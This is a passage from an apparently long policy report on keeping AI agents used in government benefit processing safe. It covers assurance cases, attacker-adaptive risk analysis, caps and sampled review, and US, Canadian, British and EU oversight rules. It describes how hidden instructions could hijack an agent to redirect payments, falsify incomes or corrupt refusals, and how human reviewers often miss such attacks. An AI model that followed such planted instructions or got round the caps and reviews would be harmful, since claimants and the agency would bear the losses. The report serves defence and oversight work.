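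*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools both work correctly. The analysis identifies loss of privacy as the harm and putting private details in an email as the unsafe behaviour. This leads to a rule, which software can enforce, that an email must not contain event details that are private from its recipient. An automated search of a formal model of the system found leaks without such rules and none with them.

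### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system's risk is acceptable. When the claim is about safety, people usually call it a safety case. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software must make such cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator.

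The benefits agency might claim that a hijacked agent can't divert more than $20,000 a day to newly changed accounts. It would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Smaller claim (illustrative) | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can redirect money only through the payment system | An assume-breach test that tried every other route |
| The payment system stops paying new accounts once the day's total reaches $15,000 | Tests just below, at and above the limit, and with invalid amounts |
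| At most $5,000 more can already be on its way | Tests with many copies of the agent running at once |

Setting out the argument like this makes its flaws easier to find. A critic might point out that a hijacked agent could send claimants a letter with a thief's phone number, and that the thief might persuade those who called to change their own accounts. The agency would then have to restrict the agent to fixed letter templates or admit that the claim doesn't cover this fraud. It would also have to review the argument whenever it gave the agent a new tool.

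An assurance case doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. UK government guidance describes risk assessments as "not an exact science" and advises organisations to settle who makes the final decision when advice conflicts.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of an attack

The usual formula for terrorism risk multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by its consequences. Researchers have argued for years about whether formulas like this work against attackers who adapt. Defenders of the formula, including Barry Ezell and colleagues, argue that experts can estimate these probabilities much as they do for natural disasters or engineering failures.

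Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can change their plans in response to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts called most likely don't happen.

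Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from the same source, an attack could kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by defending against only the plan used, or to 200,000 by defending against both. Under the standard analysis, the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender should defend only against that. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and switch to A. Defending against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

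The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted much of this criticism. It concluded that threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another, so analysts can't simply multiply them. It also concluded that ignoring an attacker's ability to switch targets tends to exaggerate the value of a defence. But it noted that game theory models, which represent the attacker's choices, weren't yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. It still recommended basing risk analysis on the three terms, as long as analysts appreciated how complex each one is.

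The benefits agency faces the same problem. If separation stops attackers from redirecting payments, half of them might switch to using hidden instructions to falsify incomes, which separation doesn't prevent. Of the 20 hijacks, ten would then reach the reviewers as false incomes and one as a change of account, so reviewers would face 11 attacks instead of the two originally estimated.

Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence whose highest expected loss is smallest, considering all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. In the example with two plans, they consider three possibilities for what the attacker can research. From their figures, the expected loss could be as high as 342,000 lives if the defender guards only against B, but no more than 144,000 if the defender guards against both.

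An agency can go further and use deterministic safeguards to limit the loss in the worst case, where the attacker hijacks the model and gets past the reviewers. The limit on records does this for leaks, and the caps on payments do it for theft. The agency doesn't need to know how likely an attack is, but it must know that the limits work and that the attacker can't get around them by another route.

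The limits also have to apply to totals, not just to single actions. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, give the example of a hidden instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service unavailable. Their system enforces any limit the user sets on a total, such as at most three emails. It also learns typical levels of activity from past tasks and asks the agent to reconsider when the agent exceeds them. But the system raises the threshold by half after each warning, so these learned thresholds can't guarantee a maximum loss.

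Limiting the worst case has drawbacks too. Tight limits delay honest claimants, and knowing the maximum loss isn't enough to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The agency therefore still needs estimates to choose between safeguards, but it shouldn't use a low estimated chance of attack to justify giving the agent access to 100,000 records.

Wrongful refusals have no such maximum, but software can still limit how many refusals the agency issues before someone checks them. For example, after every 100 refusals, it could hold any more until a caseworker has compared a random ten of the 100 with the original documents. The caseworker would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one corrupted refusal if an attack had corrupted 30 of the 100, but only about a 19% chance if it had corrupted two.

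## What government rules require

An agency could adopt any of these limits voluntarily, but government rules determine which safeguards it must have. Most rules require, in some form, that a person check the AI system's work and that the agency have a fallback, be able to stop the system, and let people appeal. Few rules require the agency to provide much proof that these safeguards work.

### The main US rule

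*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, is the main AI rule for US federal agencies. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies work. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

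OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud. An official who disagrees about a particular use has to explain why in writing. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not develop the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk
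- monitor the system's performance and security
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

OMB counts deliberate manipulation of an AI system among the risks, so these practices cover attacks as well as ordinary errors.

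The memo calls for "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". It does not define "fail-safe", so the benefits agency could comply with a rules-based system that decides 5,000 claims a week, or perhaps with a switch that turns the agent off and leaves 10,000 claims waiting. An agency that has never had a manual fallback might argue that creating one would be inconsistent with its existing practices.

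OMB's memo requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue any high-impact AI system that performs badly, and to stop using any that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. But the memo sets no time limit for cutting off a hijacked agent, and doesn't require anyone to practise doing it.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) shows that M-25-21 kept most of the structure of the 2024 memo it replaced, which Friedler helped write. The new memo no longer requires agencies to notify people harmed by an AI decision or to let people opt out. Without notice, attacks are also harder to detect, because someone who doesn't know that AI was involved in a refusal is less likely to report a fault in the system.

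### Waivers, pilots and national security

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must first find, in a written risk assessment, that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency then has to tell OMB within 30 days, review the waiver every year and publish a summary.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, where possible, let people opt out. However, a pilot can do serious harm even if it handles few cases. If the benefits agency tried out its agent on 100 claims a week but gave it access to the whole database, a hijacked agent could leak as many records in the pilot as in full service.

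The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices don't apply to the intelligence agencies. Other policies cover some of what it leaves out. For example, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) refers to a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons. But hostile states have the most reason to attack national security and intelligence systems, and in June 2026 a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

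### Deciding that a system is not high-impact

An agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it decides isn't high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. Alder (2026) explains in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not the principal basis for the decision.

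Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision and still escape the minimum practices. The objection is especially serious when someone attacks the tool. If a hidden line in a CV makes the AI recommend an unqualified applicant, the official is supposed to notice, but people often miss such errors. OPM assumes that the official's review works, so its reading removes the requirement to test the system. The benefits agency could use the same argument to exempt its agent, since a caseworker signs each decision.

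The Small Business Administration (SBA) piloted a model that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the model wasn't high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed and also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

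### How far agencies have complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using their high-impact systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results of asking 28 agencies what they had done:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 systems in use, and withdrew or retired four others |
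| Labor | Reported no non-compliant systems in use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but had not finished its monitoring rules or an independent review |
| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining systems |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its systems in use as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond |

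Homeland Security later published an updated inventory listing a high-impact system that went live in June. The department marked an appeal process as not applicable for that system. One critic told FedScoop that the system could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't consider the tool high-impact. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because agencies can also remove the duties by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, which doesn't require a yearly review. Homeland Security did this often in an earlier inventory, according to FedScoop.

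The inventories show whether an agency reports having a safeguard, but they contain little evidence that it works. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that the inventories typically describe each use in a single sentence. For example, Veterans Affairs listed systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, but a completed field for human oversight doesn't show how often doctors catch those systems' mistakes.

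Some agencies also lack the staff to do more. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) found that a small agency that supervises offenders was still working out its procedures, while larger departments had established review bodies. Compliance with earlier federal AI policies was also weak. A 2023 study that Langevin cites could confirm fewer than 40% of the actions those policies required.

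### Later rules on buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they can use contracts to require evidence that a memo does not. OMB's December 2025 memo on language models requires suppliers to describe how they trained a model and reduced its risks, and to report its accuracy and bias scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies that want to know how well a product withstands prompt injection should also ask for results from prompt injection tests.

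Around the start of October 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a clause for AI contracts. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on the proposal were relieved to see it but worried about how it would work in practice. None of these later documents replaced M-25-21, which the SBA's inspector general was still applying in September.

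### NIST's security controls

Federal agencies must also follow general rules for computer security, whether or not a system uses AI. These rules rely on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Several of its controls deal with failure:

- **Fail in known state (SC-24):** when a listed failure occurs, the system moves to a state that the agency has chosen in advance and preserves specified information.
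- **Fail-safe procedures (SI-17):** the agency lists possible failures and what the system must do after each, such as alerting an operator or shutting down.
- **Contingency planning (CP-2 and CP-4):** the agency plans how to keep essential work going and restore the system, tests the plan at intervals it chooses, and corrects any problems.

NIST's standard controls for every federal system include contingency planning and testing. Failing in a known state is standard only for the most sensitive of three classes of system. Fail-safe procedures aren't standard for any class, so an agency has to choose to add them.

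An agency also has to decide what counts as a failure. A rule that covers only crashes would miss a hijacked agent, so the benefits agency could also count its fallback trigger, ten forbidden tool calls in an hour, as a failure.

NIST is writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system, including single AI agents and groups of agents. Progress has been slow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), a project page last updated in October 2026, lists a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no public draft for agents. The October update mainly changed the project's name, following an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

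### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice on agents came in May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. It is not binding, but it is stricter than M-25-21 about which tasks an agent should do. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

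The six agencies recommend that organisations using agents start with little autonomy and extend it in stages. In uncertain situations, an agent should stop by default and refer the problem to a person. If part of the system fails, the rest should keep working where possible, and staff should be able to return the agent to an earlier version known to behave well. Until standards mature, organisations should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

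The six agencies admit that existing tests of agents may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. They warn that these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They still recommend using evaluations to decide when an agent can have more autonomy. An agency should therefore be cautious about relying on good test results to extend an agent's powers. Assume-breach tests avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

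The benefits agent doesn't meet the guidance's first condition, since it handles sensitive records and helps make decisions that affect whether people can pay their rent. An agency that followed the advice might let an agent sort incoming letters but not change bank accounts or draft refusals.

Governments are already going further than this. According to the guidance itself, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds for 2025, about twice as many as the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026).

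Staff shortages can make it hard to keep a human in the loop. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the practice "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Rojas would let agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department had good risk management and network protection. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

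Rojas has a point, because tight permissions can prevent more harm than a tired reviewer can. But they can't stop a bad decision within the agent's job. M-25-21 still requires suitable human oversight for high-impact uses, so a department without enough reviewers would have to get a waiver or give the agent a smaller role.

### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter requirements for systems with a greater likely impact. Officials answer a questionnaire covering factors such as the stakes, the kind of data and whether a decision is reversible, and their answers place the system at one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision and the department needs a contingency plan or backup system. At every level, departments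 must tell people how to challenge a decision.

Higher-level systems also need more senior approval. Friedler and Selbst explain that a senior official can approve a system at the first two levels, but the third requires approval from the head of the department and the fourth from the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. They also note that planned safeguards can lower a system's score. This rewards departments for adding safeguards, but it could also place a system at a lower level because of safeguards that turn out not to work.

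Britain relies on guidance. Its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) tells organisations to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and to make sure they can restore a known good state. Organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk should also verify the technical measures that support that oversight. The government's AI Playbook (2025), written for its own departments, calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, full testing before deployment and regular checks afterwards. Neither document sets a minimum level of performance.

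The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them in a safe state. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

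Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and manipulated inputs. Developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness but doesn't require them. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

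### Requiring a safeguard without measuring its effect

The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | Human check | Fallback | Stop or appeal | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US) | Suitable oversight | Fail-safe, when practicable | Plan to discontinue; appeal, when appropriate | System tests and monitoring, with no required result |
| SP 800-53 (US) | No general check on AI decisions | Contingency plan | Plans for security incidents; no appeal | Tests of the contingency plan |
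| Five Eyes guidance (advice) | Approval of high-impact actions | Fail-safe defaults and rollback | Interruption during a task; no appeal | Tests, including simulated attacks |
| Canadian directive | Final human decision at the top two levels | Backup at the top two levels | Ways to challenge a decision | Testing, monitoring and, at higher levels, outside review |
| British code and playbook (advice) | Meaningful control | Recovery to a known good state | Ability to intervene | Testing and regular checks |
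| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Oversight by design | Optional backup plans | Stop in a safe state; no appeal in these articles | Stated accuracy; appropriate robustness |

None of these rules specifies what share of attacks a reviewer must catch, how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent, or how many cases a fallback must handle. Suppose caseworkers at one agency stop 80% of planted attacks, while those at another stop 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. Both agencies could report having human oversight, although the second would miss more than four times as many attacks.

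There are good reasons for flexible wording. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's rules must cover systems as different as one that detects invasive bullfrogs and one that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's single technical office can't oversee thousands of systems or understand the work behind each one. It can much more easily check whether an agency has done an impact assessment than whether a medical tool is accurate enough. Langevin also argues that agencies need freedom to judge risks in their own field, but warns that protection becomes uneven when each agency designs its own procedures.

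Setting the same numerical target for every agency would also be a mistake. Stopping an agent within an hour may be fast enough for an office that sorts letters, but far too slow for one that controls traffic signals. Agencies might choose easy tests to meet the target, or stop improving once they met it.

A rule can require measurement without setting the same target for every agency. Many controls in SP 800-53 already have blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how often to test a contingency plan. Similarly, OMB could require each agency to specify how quickly staff must be able to stop a high-impact system, how many cases its fallback must handle and what share of planted attacks its reviewers must catch. The agency would then test itself against those figures and give the results to its inspector general. It wouldn't have to publish all of them, since knowing about a low detection rate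 would help an attacker.
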